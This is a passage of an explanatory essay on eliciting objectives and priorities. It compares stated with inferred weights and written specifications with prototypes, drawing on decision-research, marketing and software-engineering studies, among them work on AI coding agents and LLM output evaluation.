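But the controls can't show that the students had the recognised objectives before they saw the list. Recognised objectives were, by definition, ones the student had ticked. No student had ticked the bogus objective, and most had not ticked the baseline. So the comparison shows that students still valued what they had picked five days earlier more than what they had not picked. We would expect the same result if they had adopted those objectives while ticking them. The bogus objective, mentoring other employees, is also an odd aim for a summer intern, so students' rejection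 of it is weak evidence that they would have rejected a more tempting one.

A better test would vary the list. In the three studies of 2008, students ticked about half of the items on the master list, whatever the decision. If a list uncovers objectives that people already have, then doubling its length should eventually stop adding ticks, because people will have found all their objectives. If people adopt whatever sounds sensible, they should keep ticking more items as the list grows. Researchers could also add plausible objectives to some people's lists and check a month later whether those people mention them without help, or would give up any salary for them. Neither paper reports such a test.

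The truth is probably in between, and may differ from item to item. Someone who cares about her career has a real basis for wanting good contacts, even if she had never put it that way before. Bond and colleagues allow for this in their later paper, where they write that people either recall objectives or construct them from more general knowledge. Whoever writes a checklist would then have some influence over which specific objectives she adopts, but little over whether she cares about her career.

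### Getting more from memory without a master list

Evidence that the students had more objectives than they first wrote down would be more convincing if they could produce the extra ones without seeing them on a list. The 2010 paper reports three experiments on this.

In the first, 20 doctoral students listed their objectives for choosing a dissertation topic. They then got a second page divided into categories, such as professional objectives after graduating and personal objectives while a student. They listed an average of 7.25 objectives at first and added another 4.5, which they rated nearly as important as the first ones (7.3 against 7.7 out of 9). The improvement could have come from the categories or simply from having another try.

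The second experiment separated these by helping some of its 158 MBA students at the start and giving no one a second try. Students who got a blank page listed an average of 9.2 objectives, and those who got category headings listed 12.7. But when they saw the master list, both groups recognised an average of 7.9 objectives they had missed. The headings made people's lists more specific but no more complete.

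A third group got four sample objectives, such as "school reputation", to start them off. This seems to have made recall worse, since they later recognised an average of 10.8 objectives that they had failed to list. Memory researchers call this effect part-list cuing, where showing people some items from a set can make the others harder to recall. All four samples were about reputation or teaching quality, which may have kept the students' attention on those topics.

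In the third experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.39 objectives each for an internship and then got one of six requests to add more. Five of the six requests began with a warning that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives on a first attempt, and that most can find more with a little extra thought.

| Request | Objectives added, on average | Students who added at least one |
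|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any, under four category headings | 3.56 | 81% |

The warning helped most. A polite request to check the list had almost no effect, presumably because most students thought they had finished. A higher target also helped, although students who had to add at least nine objectives added only about five on average. Adding category headings to the warning did not reliably increase its effect.

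Students rated the added objectives about as important as the original ones (7.23 against 7.28), so they don't seem to have been padding their lists. But the warning had told them that missed objectives are just as important as listed ones, which may have influenced the ratings. Nobody had suggested any particular objective to the students who got the warning without headings, so their additions came from their own memory and reasoning. Those additions are better evidence than ticks on a master list that people want more than they first write down.

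Haag, Zürcher and Lienert (2019), in *Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning*, tested similar aids outside business schools, with 71 people who had a stake in Swiss wastewater planning. Without help, participants named 3.3 objectives on average. Category headings and imagining other people's perspectives did not help substantially, but with a master list the average rose to 12. They also found that five to nine people were enough to produce all the distinct objectives in each decision, so a manager without a checklist could get much of the benefit by asking half a dozen colleagues.

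Bond and colleagues advise people to write their own list, try to double its length, and only then look at a master list or talk to others. Someone who reads another person's list first may never come up with her own ideas.

### Value-focused thinking

Keeney had been arguing for years that people should work out their objectives before looking at options, then use those objectives to create alternatives. He calls this value-focused thinking. In alternative-focused thinking, which he considers the usual habit, people start from the options already available and pick the best. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* gives air pollution standards as an example. People who develop them have usually concentrated on the parts per million of each pollutant in the air. If they asked the people affected what they valued, they would also hear about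 health and visibility.

A manager who only approves or rejects plans has to use alternative-focused thinking, because she starts from whatever the drafter brings. If Keeney is right, some good plans never get drafted as a result.

Several experiments support him, with qualifications. Orfelio León had one group define objectives before proposing solutions to a problem, while another group proposed solutions first. Selart and Johansen report in *Understanding the Role of Value-Focused Thinking in Idea Management* that the group that began with objectives produced more solutions and more varied ones.

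Selart and Johansen got a different result when they asked 65 human-resources employees in Sweden how their organisation could save 20,000 kronor. Half also received a set of objectives. They came up with fewer ideas (about 12 each, against 17 in the other group), but the researchers, who didn't know which group each idea came from, rated their ideas more innovative (4.38 against 3.42 out of 5). The more innovative ideas may not have been more useful. The group without objectives suggested measures such as introducing more fees and cutting staff benefits, while the group with objectives suggested better leadership and staff health programmes, which might not save 20,000 kronor within the year.

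The researchers gave the employees their objectives, whereas Keeney wants people to work out their own. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of his method but closer to delegation, where a drafter works from objectives someone else has written.

The method has also done well in tests by Keeney and a frequent collaborator. Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, found that people thought of fewer than half of their alternatives for important decisions, and that the ones they overlooked were as good on average as the ones they found. Using objectives as prompts increased both the number and the quality of alternatives. Siebert (2016), in *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?*, adds that such prompts can make up for a lack of experience in some decisions. The manager therefore has a reason to write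 down her objectives even if she trusts herself to recognise a good plan, because a drafter who has never moved an office may produce better plans with the list.

### A checklist before the plan

Nobody in these studies read a plan, so people's success at recognising objectives doesn't show that they do better by approving plans than by specifying them. The students read lists of objectives, each in a short phrase that they could accept or reject. The manager can do the same before any plan exists, and she would still be specifying what she wants, but with prompts. A checklist might remind her in March that she needs a room for confidential interviews, when the consultant can still look for buildings that have one. If she remembers only when she reviews his plan in May, he may have to start again.

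The checklist would also help her if she kept it beside her while reviewing the plan, so the research supports using one however she directs the drafter.

A draft plan can remind her of some of her objectives. Keeney recommends listing the pros and cons of specific alternatives as a way to find objectives, and a plan with an hour's commute will remind people that commuting matters. Bond and colleagues similarly suggest trial periods, because people who live with an option for a while notice what they like or dislike about it. But a plan works best as a reminder of the objectives it obviously fails to meet.

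The obvious candidates to write the checklist for an office move are the consultant and an AI system. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert compared AI-written objectives for six organisational and policy decisions with lists that decision analysts had published. They scored the AI lists from 1 to 7 on nine properties. Most individual objectives were reasonable, and the lists had a median score of 6.25 for being understandable. But the lists scored badly as sets, with medians of 2.75 for completeness and 2 for conciseness. A typical list had 20 overlapping items, many of them means objectives, even when the AI was told to leave these out. The lists for automated driving omitted speed and comfort, and those for evacuating large buildings omitted the risk to rescuers.

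The scored lists came from GPT-4o mini, a small model now well behind the best ones, so current systems might do better. How good a list needs to be also depends on its purpose. Keeney, whose own published list was one of the benchmarks, said of the two evacuation lists that "both lists are better than most individuals could create", but he would not use either to evaluate options formally. A manager who only wants reminders can tolerate overlap, but a missing item is more serious if she assumes from the list's length that it is complete. Simon and Siebert warn against simply accepting the first AI list, and recommend that people brainstorm on their own beforehand so that the AI's suggestions don't anchor them.

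If the consultant writes the checklist, he gains some of the influence he would have had by choosing the plans. He could leave out "can give up space early" because he earns more on long leases. The manager can guard against this more easily than against a biased selection of buildings, since she can write her own list first and borrow a second one from another firm that has moved.

It's still unclear how much she would gain. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions. Some missing objectives won't matter, because all the realistic options satisfy them equally well. A longer list also creates a new difficulty, because the consultant will soon find that no building satisfies all 14 ticked objectives, and he will need to know how much each one matters.

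## Stated priorities compared with priorities inferred from choices

The obvious way for a manager to tell a consultant what she wants in a building is to give each objective a weight, a number for how much it counts in the overall judgment. The consultant can ask her for the weights, or he can show her some buildings and infer the weights from how much she likes each one. If people judge plans better than they can specify them, the inferred weights should predict her choices better than the stated ones. Researchers have compared the two for decades, and stated weights have often done better than their reputation suggests.

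### Adding up weights and scores

Both methods usually rely on the additive model, in which an option's value is the sum of weight times score over all its attributes:

V = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is the option's score on one attribute, from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best, and the weights (w) add up to 1. Suppose the manager gives rent a weight of 0.5, commuting 0.3 and quiet 0.2. If the canal building scores 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 on these, its value is (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.67.

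To infer her weights instead, the consultant describes four imaginary buildings and has her rate each one out of 100. She gives 10 to a building that is worst on everything. The other three are each best on one thing and worst on the rest, and she gives 34 to the one with the best rent, 50 to the one with the best commute and 26 to the quietest. So the best rent added 24 points, the best commute 40 and the most quiet 16. Dividing each by the total of 80 gives weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

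| | Rent | Commute | Quiet | Value with stated weights | Value with inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated weights | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | | |
| Inferred weights | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | | |
| Canal building | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Station building | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

He would recommend the canal building if he went by what she said, and the station building if he went by how she rated.

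Real ratings are less tidy, so researchers collect more of them than they need and use regression to find the weights whose predictions come closest to the ratings. Psychologists call this *policy capturing*. For example, they might have a doctor judge dozens of cases and call the resulting weights her policy. Market researchers use *conjoint analysis*, in which people rate, rank or choose among products that differ on several attributes. *A Comparison of Conjoint Measurement with Self-Explicated Approaches* (Sattler and Hensel-Börner, 2000) puts its commercial use at probably more than 1,000 applications a year in the 1990s.

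The additive model simplifies by assuming that enough of one good thing can make up for any lack of another, and that each attribute contributes the same amount whatever the others are. The second assumption is often false for plans. For example, early access to a building is worth little if the internet line won't be ready until July.

When stated and inferred weights disagree, most researchers use people's choices as the standard, which favours judgment over stated priorities. If the manager gave commuting so much weight in her choices because her train was late that morning, the inferred weights would include her bad mood, and a researcher would count her calmer stated weights as wrong. This kind of comparison can show that stated weights come close to people's choices, but not that they are better than the choices.

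### The case for poor self-insight

*Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) gives an example of how misstating priorities can lead to a bad choice. A customer tells a car salesman that she mainly wants to drive off-road, when she cares most about fuel economy. She leaves with a Jeep and spends $100 a week on petrol.

The older research suggested that such mistakes were common. In a typical experiment, people judged a long series of cases and then said how heavily they had weighted each attribute. The researchers compared these answers with weights estimated from the judgments by regression, and the two often matched poorly. Gregory and colleagues' claim that people use fewer cues than they say they do is in the same tradition.

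The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in an influential 1977 paper that people mostly can't observe what drives their judgments and that they make up plausible explanations afterwards. In one demonstration, shoppers tended to pick the rightmost pair from a row of identical stockings but did not give its position as a reason.

This is good evidence that people miss some influences on their choices. It is weaker evidence that they can't specify what they want, because no shopper wants her stockings chosen by position. If she had sent someone else with a written description, she would rightly have left position out. The manager's case is different because she does want rent and commuting to count.

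The experiments that measured weights are closer to her case, but they also had problems. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, point out that the researchers assumed everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up, when many people simplify. Someone who looks only at rent may report this accurately and still appear confused to a researcher who has fitted the wrong model. The participants were also mostly small groups of undergraduates with nothing at stake. Cash and Oppenheimer add that the regressions gave noisy estimates, and that making more than 100 judgments in a row may tire people or push them into shortcuts they wouldn't normally take.

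### Picking out one's own policy

People might know their priorities without being able to state them as numerical weights. Reilly and Doherty therefore tested recognition, in 1989 and again in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992). They showed people an array of policies and asked them to pick out their own. People succeeded far more often than they would have by chance.

This result supports both sides of the argument about delegation. It suggests that people know more about their priorities than the older studies indicated, which favours specification. But they showed this knowledge by recognising a policy that someone else had written down, and approvers also rely on recognition.

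*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) reports a test of whether 32 British family doctors could recognise their own prescribing policies. Each doctor tried to pick out her own from sets that also included other doctors' policies. Some sets contained policies that the doctors had stated, and others contained policies that the researchers had derived statistically from the doctors' prescribing. The doctors were no better at identifying the policies they had stated themselves than the derived ones.

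In a second study, the researchers recorded which information 30 family doctors looked at while deciding what to prescribe. This information resembled what the doctors said had influenced them, but not the weights inferred from their decisions. The doctors may have known what they paid attention to and mistaken it for what affected their decisions. For example, a doctor can check every patient's age and still prescribe the same drug at 50 as at 70.

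The manager could easily make this mistake. She may look at floor area first in every listing and tell the consultant it matters enormously, even though every building he shows her is big enough and floor area never affects her choice. If he believes her, he'll put too much effort into finding extra space.

### People who had just made a hundred choices

Morris and colleagues ran the most thorough recent test, with about 300 Americans recruited online for each study. In three of their five studies, people made 100 choices, each between two options. The options were either rental homes, described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and traffic, or real films, described by attributes such as plot and dialogue. People who chose among films later had to watch the trailer for one of their choices, which gave them a small reason to choose honestly.

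After choosing, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read descriptions of three common shortcuts, such as deciding based on a single attribute, and said whether they had used them. The researchers fitted several models to each person's choices, including some with shortcuts, and compared the best-fitting weights with the reported ones. Only 40% of people had chosen the way the older studies assumed.

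The table gives the average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Everyone, all nine attributes | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
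| Only each person's three heaviest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |

These numbers are high, at least for homes. About half the people choosing homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding these people made little difference to the result. The result also surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, whose predictions of the correlation averaged 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more.

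People were less accurate at reporting which shortcuts they had used. Between 35% and 47% got the whole combination right, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

In the other two studies, observers saw all of one person's choices and tried to infer that person's weights, with a bonus for accuracy. Their average correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So a consultant who watched the manager choose between a hundred pairs of buildings and relied on his own impressions would probably still learn more about her priorities by asking her. With the right software, he could fit a model to her choices, as the researchers did, but their simulations indicated that he would need about a hundred choices to do it accurately, and few managers would make that many for an office move.

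Cash and Oppenheimer's method requires far fewer choices. Each person makes 14, each time picking one home from a set of three, and a statistical model fills the gaps in their answers partly from other people's choices. They found that people who knew their weights better were more satisfied with their choices. This suggests that self-knowledge is useful as well as measurable, although the evidence is correlational.

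These findings may not fully carry over to a written brief. Morris and colleagues say that they tested reports about past choices, not predictions of future ones. Their participants were told at the start to pay attention to how they chose, then practised on the same nine attributes a hundred times, with every attribute set out in a table. Anyone who began without clear priorities had plenty of time to settle on a rule and would have remembered it when questioned. The manager writes her brief before she has seen a single building. Based on these results, she could probably explain her priorities well after a long day of comparing listings, which is a good reason to let her revise the brief then.

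Hauser, Dong and Ding raise the same concern about market research in *Self-Reflection and Articulated Consumer Preferences*. Product developers often just talk to consumers or run focus groups. All such methods rely on the preferences people express lasting until they go shopping. Hauser and colleagues suggest that whether they last may depend on first giving people tasks that make them reflect on what they want.

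### Stated weights as predictors

Market researchers mainly want to predict which product a person will choose, so they have compared stated weights with conjoint analysis by how well each predicts that choice.

If people judge better than they specify, conjoint analysis should outperform stated weights, since it works from people's reactions to products. Sattler and Hensel-Börner attribute part of its popularity to this presumed superiority, but write that empirical studies have often failed to find it. They question whether conjoint analysis is worth the expense where it has no clear advantage, since stated weights are quicker and cheaper to collect.

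In a 1997 study, Srinivasan and Park collected people's stated weights, then ran a conjoint analysis on the attributes that mattered most to each person and combined the two. The stated weights alone predicted slightly better than the combination, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This was surprising because the combination used the stated weights and added more information, so it should have predicted at least as well.

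Netzer and Srinivasan (2011), in *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences*, later tried to improve how researchers ask people about their preferences. In the traditional method, people rate how much they like each level of an attribute and then rate how important each attribute is. This lets them rate every attribute as important. Dividing 100 points among the attributes forces them to make trade-offs, but this becomes very hard with ten or more attributes.

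Their solution has people rank the attributes and then divide 100 points between only two at a time. A computer picks the pairs. It begins with the top, middle and bottom attributes in the ranking, and provisionally assumes that the importance of the others falls in a straight line between them. Then it works out where this assumption could be most wrong:

largest possible error = (importance of upper attribute − importance of lower attribute) × number of attributes in between ÷ 2

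One participant was ranking 12 features of digital cameras. After three questions, the importance estimates were 21.36 for resolution (top), 8.48 for battery life (middle) and 0.70 for video (bottom). Four features lay between resolution and battery life, so the error there could be as large as 12.88 × 4 ÷ 2 = 25.8. Five lay between battery life and video, so the error there could be as large as 7.78 × 5 ÷ 2 = 19.5. Because the possible error was larger in the upper group, the computer next asked about price, which was in the middle of that group.

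Netzer and Srinivasan tested the method by having people, mostly students, rank sets of four cameras or four laptops. They checked how often each method predicted the top choice. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| | Cameras, 12 attributes | Laptops, 14 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Stated weights, adaptive questions | 61% | 54% |
| Stated weights, simple ratings | 45% | not tested |
| Stated weights, fixed set of paired questions | not tested | 46% |
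| Adaptive conjoint analysis | 40% | 46% |
| Fast polyhedral method (another adaptive conjoint method) | 44% | not tested |

The two conjoint methods added 21 comparisons between partly described cameras to the simple importance ratings, but the extra comparisons did not help. Ranking the attributes and answering one question about a pair of them was enough to reach 52% for cameras. Five to seven such questions worked about as well as the full set.

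So the manager can state her priorities much better if the consultant asks the right questions. She could rank them and answer half a dozen questions about trade-offs in a few minutes, and he would learn more from her answers than from a long list of things she calls "very important".

This research is the most direct evidence against the idea that people judge better than they specify, but there are reasons not to rely on it too heavily. Srinivasan had worked on stated-weight methods since the 1980s, so he was testing an improved version of his own approach. When the researchers used a more sophisticated analysis that pools information across people, the advantage on laptops also shrank to 55% against 51% and was no longer statistically reliable.

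A bigger limitation is that stated weights beat judgments from adaptive conjoint analysis, in which people compare two partial descriptions that differ on two or three attributes. That isn't much like looking at a complete plan. In choice-based conjoint analysis, people pick from sets of competing products, which is closer to what an approver does. In a direct comparison, this method predicted choices decisively better than stated weights. Netzer and Srinivasan did not test their own method against it, partly because people struggle with so many attributes at once.

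Conjoint analysis may also work better when people have a real stake in their answers. Schramm (2025), in *Incentive alignment in conjoint analysis*, notes that most conjoint studies are hypothetical, which can bias answers, and describes real stakes as one way to get truthful answers and more accurate predictions. Netzer and Srinivasan gave their participants no such stakes, but expect that real ones would improve stated weights too.

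Even at the best result, 61%, someone who bought cameras for these people using their stated weights would have missed their favourite about two times in five. The sets were deliberately difficult, with no camera better than another on everything, and some people might have chosen differently on another day. Still, a manager who saw all four options could have picked the one she liked. The marketing studies bear on whether a drafter should work from her stated priorities or her reactions to examples, but they don't show that he should go ahead without letting her see the plan.

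They also start from a list of attributes that the researchers chose. People only had to weigh those attributes, so nobody could leave out an objective the way the business students did when they wrote their own lists.

### A weight depends on the range of the options

Weights also depend on the range of options, a problem unrelated to self-knowledge. In the additive model, the worst level scores 0 and the best scores 1, so the weight on cost is the value of going from the most expensive plan to the cheapest. If the range of costs changes, the same weight applies to a different saving.

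Suppose the manager gives cost a weight of 0.6 and speed 0.4, and the slowest plan takes 10 weeks longer than the fastest. Each week saved is then worth 0.4 ÷ 10 = 0.04. If the plans' costs span £100,000, each pound saved is worth 0.6 ÷ 100,000. Dividing the value of a week by the value of a pound shows how much she would pay to finish a week sooner:

0.04 ÷ (0.6 ÷ £100,000) ≈ £6,700

Now the consultant adds a plan to buy a building outright, and the costs span £4 million. With the same weights, a week becomes worth:

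0.04 ÷ (0.6 ÷ £4,000,000) ≈ £267,000

She hasn't changed her mind, but to keep valuing a week at about £6,700, she would have to raise the weight on cost to about 0.98 and cut the weight on speed to about 0.02. People probably couldn't work out these weights without a calculator.

The difference can decide which plan wins. Suppose one plan costs £50,000 less than another but takes a week longer. If the costs of all the plans span £100,000, the saving is worth 0.3 and the lost week 0.04, so the cheaper plan scores higher. If they span £4 million, the saving is worth only 0.0075, and the faster plan scores higher. A consultant who wanted to sell a client the faster plan could therefore add a very expensive plan that nobody would choose, without changing the client's weights.

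People would avoid this problem if they adjusted their weights whenever the range changed, but Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in a 1993 experiment that they adjust too little. People seem to report a general sense that cost matters more than speed, whether the costs differ by thousands or millions. This is understandable because "cost matters more than speed" sounds complete, even though it doesn't specify how much cost or how much speed.

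One remedy is to include the range in the question. Netzer and Srinivasan showed people the levels of an attribute and had them judge how valuable it would be to go from the worst to the best. The consultant could likewise ask whether the manager would rather save £100,000 or 10 weeks. Morris and colleagues' participants also knew the ranges, because they had seen a hundred pairs of options. So the good results for stated weights come from people who knew the ranges. A weight that the manager writes down in March, before the consultant has looked for any buildings, has no fixed meaning, however well she knows herself.

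She could instead state a rate of exchange, such as "I would pay up to £7,000 to finish a week sooner". Its meaning would not change if the consultant added an expensive plan. But the rate is a price, and the experiments with bets suggest that people may weigh things differently when they name a price than when they choose. The rate might also vary, since the tenth week in temporary offices could be much worse than the first.

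Limits avoid the problem more simply. "Out by 30 June" and "rent may rise by at most a tenth" mean the same thing whichever buildings the consultant finds. But limits are crude, because he would have to turn down an otherwise ideal building if its rent were 11% higher, unless he thought to ask her first.

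## Software specified in advance and software judged from prototypes

People who commission software, like the office manager, can either say what they want before anyone builds it or react to something half built. The two approaches are easier to compare in software than in offices, because several teams can build the same program.

A requirements handbook includes a short scene in its chapter *Risk reduction through prototyping*. Lori, a business analyst, asks Sharon what her firm's buyers need from a new system for tracking chemicals. Sharon says she can't describe it, but she'll know it when she sees it. Software engineers, including Barry Boehm, abbreviate "I'll know it when I see it" to IKIWISI.

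Analysts dread the answer because developers then have to guess what to build, and guess again each time Sharon rejects the result. If she rejects a screen with 12 fields without saying why, she might object to the number of fields, their order, or a missing button for reporting spills. When each guess took weeks of programming, it made sense to get the requirements in writing first. The alternative was a prototype, a rough working version for people to try before anyone built the real thing.

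### Written specifications for AI coding agents

AI agents can now produce a working prototype in minutes. In *vibe coding*, a developer tells an agent in a chat what she wants, tries the result and asks for changes. In *spec-driven development*, she and the agent first write a document describing what the software should do, and the agent then builds from it.

Vibe coding originally meant accepting code without reviewing it, but according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), people who do it also inspect, test and edit the code. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports that experienced developers don't vibe code in the original sense. So the choice for professionals is usually whether to write a specification in addition to reviewing the result.

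*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of such specifications so far. It draws on Reddit discussions, 266 popular code repositories and interviews with 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development. It also reports specification files in more than 73,000 public repositories, with almost all of the files added since the start of 2025.

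The agents wrote most of these specifications. The developer explained what she had in mind, answered the agent's questions, and then read and corrected its draft. In spec-driven development, the developer's role is therefore partly to approve, though she first approves a description of the software instead of the software itself.

Some interviewees found this helped them work out what they wanted. One reads each draft and asks, "is that what I want?" But what they wanted kept developing after the agent began to build. Some people who started with only a vague idea made a prototype before they wrote anything. One said that "the more you create, the better you'll become at knowing what you want".

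The drafts help only if somebody reads them. Most of the interviewees who used the tools, rather than built them, read specifications only in part or had other agents review them. Agarwal and colleagues warn that when one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can end up in all three. Reading specifications properly also takes skill. *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (2026), on a student project course, describes the method as needing more expertise than vibe coding, because developers must understand and verify what the agent has written.

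Developers write specifications mainly for large new features and skip them for small changes, bug fixes and emergencies. A manager might similarly write a brief for an office move but not for an order of chairs.

It's unclear how much the specifications improve the software. Most practitioners thought specifications made agents more reliable, but couldn't separate this from the effect of better models. One team on Reddit compared the two methods and found that working from specifications took about twice as long and required the model to process two to three times as much text, but they "couldn't prove it improved the code". Developers' impressions are also unreliable. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites a study in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down, although they thought they were working faster.

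Agarwal and colleagues suggest that writing a specification may help less by informing the agent than by making the developer work out her goals. To test this, they propose having some developers write a specification and give it to the agent, some write one and withhold it, and some write none. If the second group did as well as the first, a manager could get most of the benefit of a brief by writing it, even if nobody else read it.

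### Seven student teams in 1982

*Prototyping Versus Specifying* (Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt, 1984) compared the two approaches directly. Seven student teams had ten weeks to build the same program, an interactive calculator that estimates the cost of a software project. Four teams wrote a requirements specification and a design specification before the final product. The other three had to build a prototype and try it out by the halfway point.

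Afterwards the three researchers tried each program and scored it from 0 to 10 on four qualities. *Prototyping and Specifying*, a later article by Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), gives the average scores.

| | Specifying (4 teams) | Prototyping (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 |
| Hours of work | 584 | 325 |
| Lines per hour | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Ease of learning | 3.71 | 4.89 |
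| Ease of use | 3.25 | 4.67 |
| Functionality | 6.08 | 4.78 |
| Robustness (protection from crashes and lost data) | 5.13 | 3.89 |
| Total score | 18.17 | 18.23 |

The prototyping teams wrote about 40% less code and did about 45% less work than the specifying teams. Both groups wrote code at nearly the same speed, so the prototyping teams saved time mainly by writing less of it. The specifying teams produced more coherent designs and software that was easier to integrate.

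The total scores are almost identical, but they count all four qualities equally. A hospital would probably care more about crashes than about how easy the program is to learn, so it would prefer the specified versions. Someone who needs a rough estimate twice a year might prefer the prototyped ones.

The pattern makes sense given what people can notice in a prototype. An awkward menu annoys anyone who tries the program for five minutes, but a crash caused by typing a letter in place of a number goes unnoticed until someone makes that mistake. Writing a specification gives people a reason to think about such cases. It also gives programmers a clear goal. A book excerpt from the publisher Dorset House describes simple experiments in which programmers who were told what was wanted were quite likely to deliver it.

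The same probably applies to office plans. When the manager walks through the canal building, she'll notice that the kitchen is too small, but not that the lease makes the firm pay for the roof.

Seven teams are too few to establish much. There are 35 ways to divide seven teams into groups of four and three, so if the method made no difference, the three prototyping teams would still write the three shortest programs about 3% of the time. Even a result like that would be only moderately strong evidence, and the researchers compared the teams on many measures, which made it more likely that at least one would show such a result by chance.

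The prototyping teams were also more experienced. Their members averaged 53 months of programming, including 18 in Pascal, the language they used. Members of the specifying teams averaged 36 months, including 7 in Pascal. Some of the saving may have come from the prototyping teams' greater experience in writing short programs.

The task favoured prototyping too. About 70% of the code in both groups was for the user interface, the part people can best judge by trying it. The calculations came from a model Boehm had already published, so nobody had to discover what the program should calculate.

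This also makes the experiment an imperfect test of Sharon's claim. The researchers scored the programs themselves, and one of the researchers had invented the model the programs used. We can learn from the results what developers gain by trying out their own drafts, but much less about whether a client who can't describe what she needs will recognise it.

### Teams that did both

Boehm and his colleagues concluded that most large projects, and many small ones, should mix the two methods. Boehm later proposed a procedure for this, which he called the spiral model. A project goes through a series of cycles, each with four steps:

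1. Set the objectives, alternatives and constraints for this cycle.
2. Identify the uncertainties that put the project at most risk, and decide how to resolve them.
3. Resolve them, with a prototype, a specification or both, and check the result.
4. Plan the next cycle.

Under this procedure, the manager could choose whether to specify or approve as she went, depending on what worried her most. If it was the internet connection, she would write down the speed she needed and have the consultant check it. If it was whether people could concentrate in an open-plan office, she would borrow one for a day.

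Mathiassen and colleagues tested the spiral model in 1990 with five students in Aalborg, who formed two teams and built the same cost calculator. Their programs averaged 7.17 for functionality, 7.84 for robustness, 7.00 for ease of use and 6.00 for ease of learning. All four averages are higher than those of either group in the first experiment.

But the students also worked longer, averaging 743 hours per team. They had better computers and fewer competing courses, and they helped design the experiment. Two of the three people who scored their work were their supervisors. Mathiassen and colleagues accept that the absolute scores aren't comparable, and look at how each group's scores were spread across the four qualities.

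The two mixed teams and the prototyping teams all had fairly even scores, though the prototyping teams' scores were all low. The more interesting difference is in robustness, which was the prototyping teams' worst score and the mixed teams' best. We would expect this if specifications help people anticipate problems that they wouldn't come across when trying a draft. This is only weak evidence, because two teams can differ a great deal even when they use the same method. For example, one of the Aalborg teams wrote 9.3 lines an hour and the other wrote 4.6.

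Mathiassen and colleagues give a more general reason for mixing the methods, which is that each creates a problem the other can help to solve. They call this the principle of limited reduction. A written specification simplifies the situation, which creates doubt about whether the simplified version is accurate. Experimenting reduces doubt but gives people more information to deal with. A one-page brief might leave out what matters most about an office, while visits to 15 buildings would give the manager more impressions than she could compare.

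### Criteria that change as people grade

Developers who build products on language models have to judge a large volume of text, so they often write down criteria for a good output and have a program, or another language model, check thousands of outputs against them. This works best if the developers know their criteria in advance.

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine experienced practitioners use EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks of a language model's outputs. In the standard task, the model extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. EvalGen used GPT-4, now an old model, to suggest criteria for judging the outputs, and the practitioners could edit or replace these criteria. They also graded outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen looked for checks that matched their grades.

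The practitioners needed criteria to grade, but grading led them to revise those criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift* and observed two kinds.

People sometimes added a criterion after seeing a new type of bad output, and sometimes reinterpreted one they already had. For example, two people began by requiring every extracted entity to be a proper noun, and marked down any output that broke this rule. After seeing that the outputs varied in this respect, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

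Hashtags caused similar trouble. One person noticed that some outputs kept the hashtag from the tweet, while others gave the name without the symbol, as with "Nike". The person then had to decide whether the name alone was acceptable, and remarked that "it's hard to know until you see it".

The two people who graded some outputs before choosing any criteria found this very useful, and another wished the tool had made everyone look at 20 examples first. But the suggested criteria also helped, and eight of the nine people were pleasantly surprised that the list reflected what they wanted. Similarly, business students readily ticked objectives they had failed to write down.

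Shankar and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to determine criteria completely before people judge outputs. That is a strong claim to base on sessions of about an hour with nine people, most of whom worked on a task the researchers had supplied. People might have firmer criteria for a product they had maintained for a year. The researchers doubt that more time would settle people's criteria, because people were adapting them to the outputs in front of them, and a different model would produce different outputs. They compare this to how teachers revise a marking scheme as they discover which mistakes their students make.

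One participant twice gave an output a bad grade to be consistent with earlier grades, not because the output seemed bad. Someone reading the grades later would take them as evidence of what the participant wanted.

### Drawing out preferences with questions and examples

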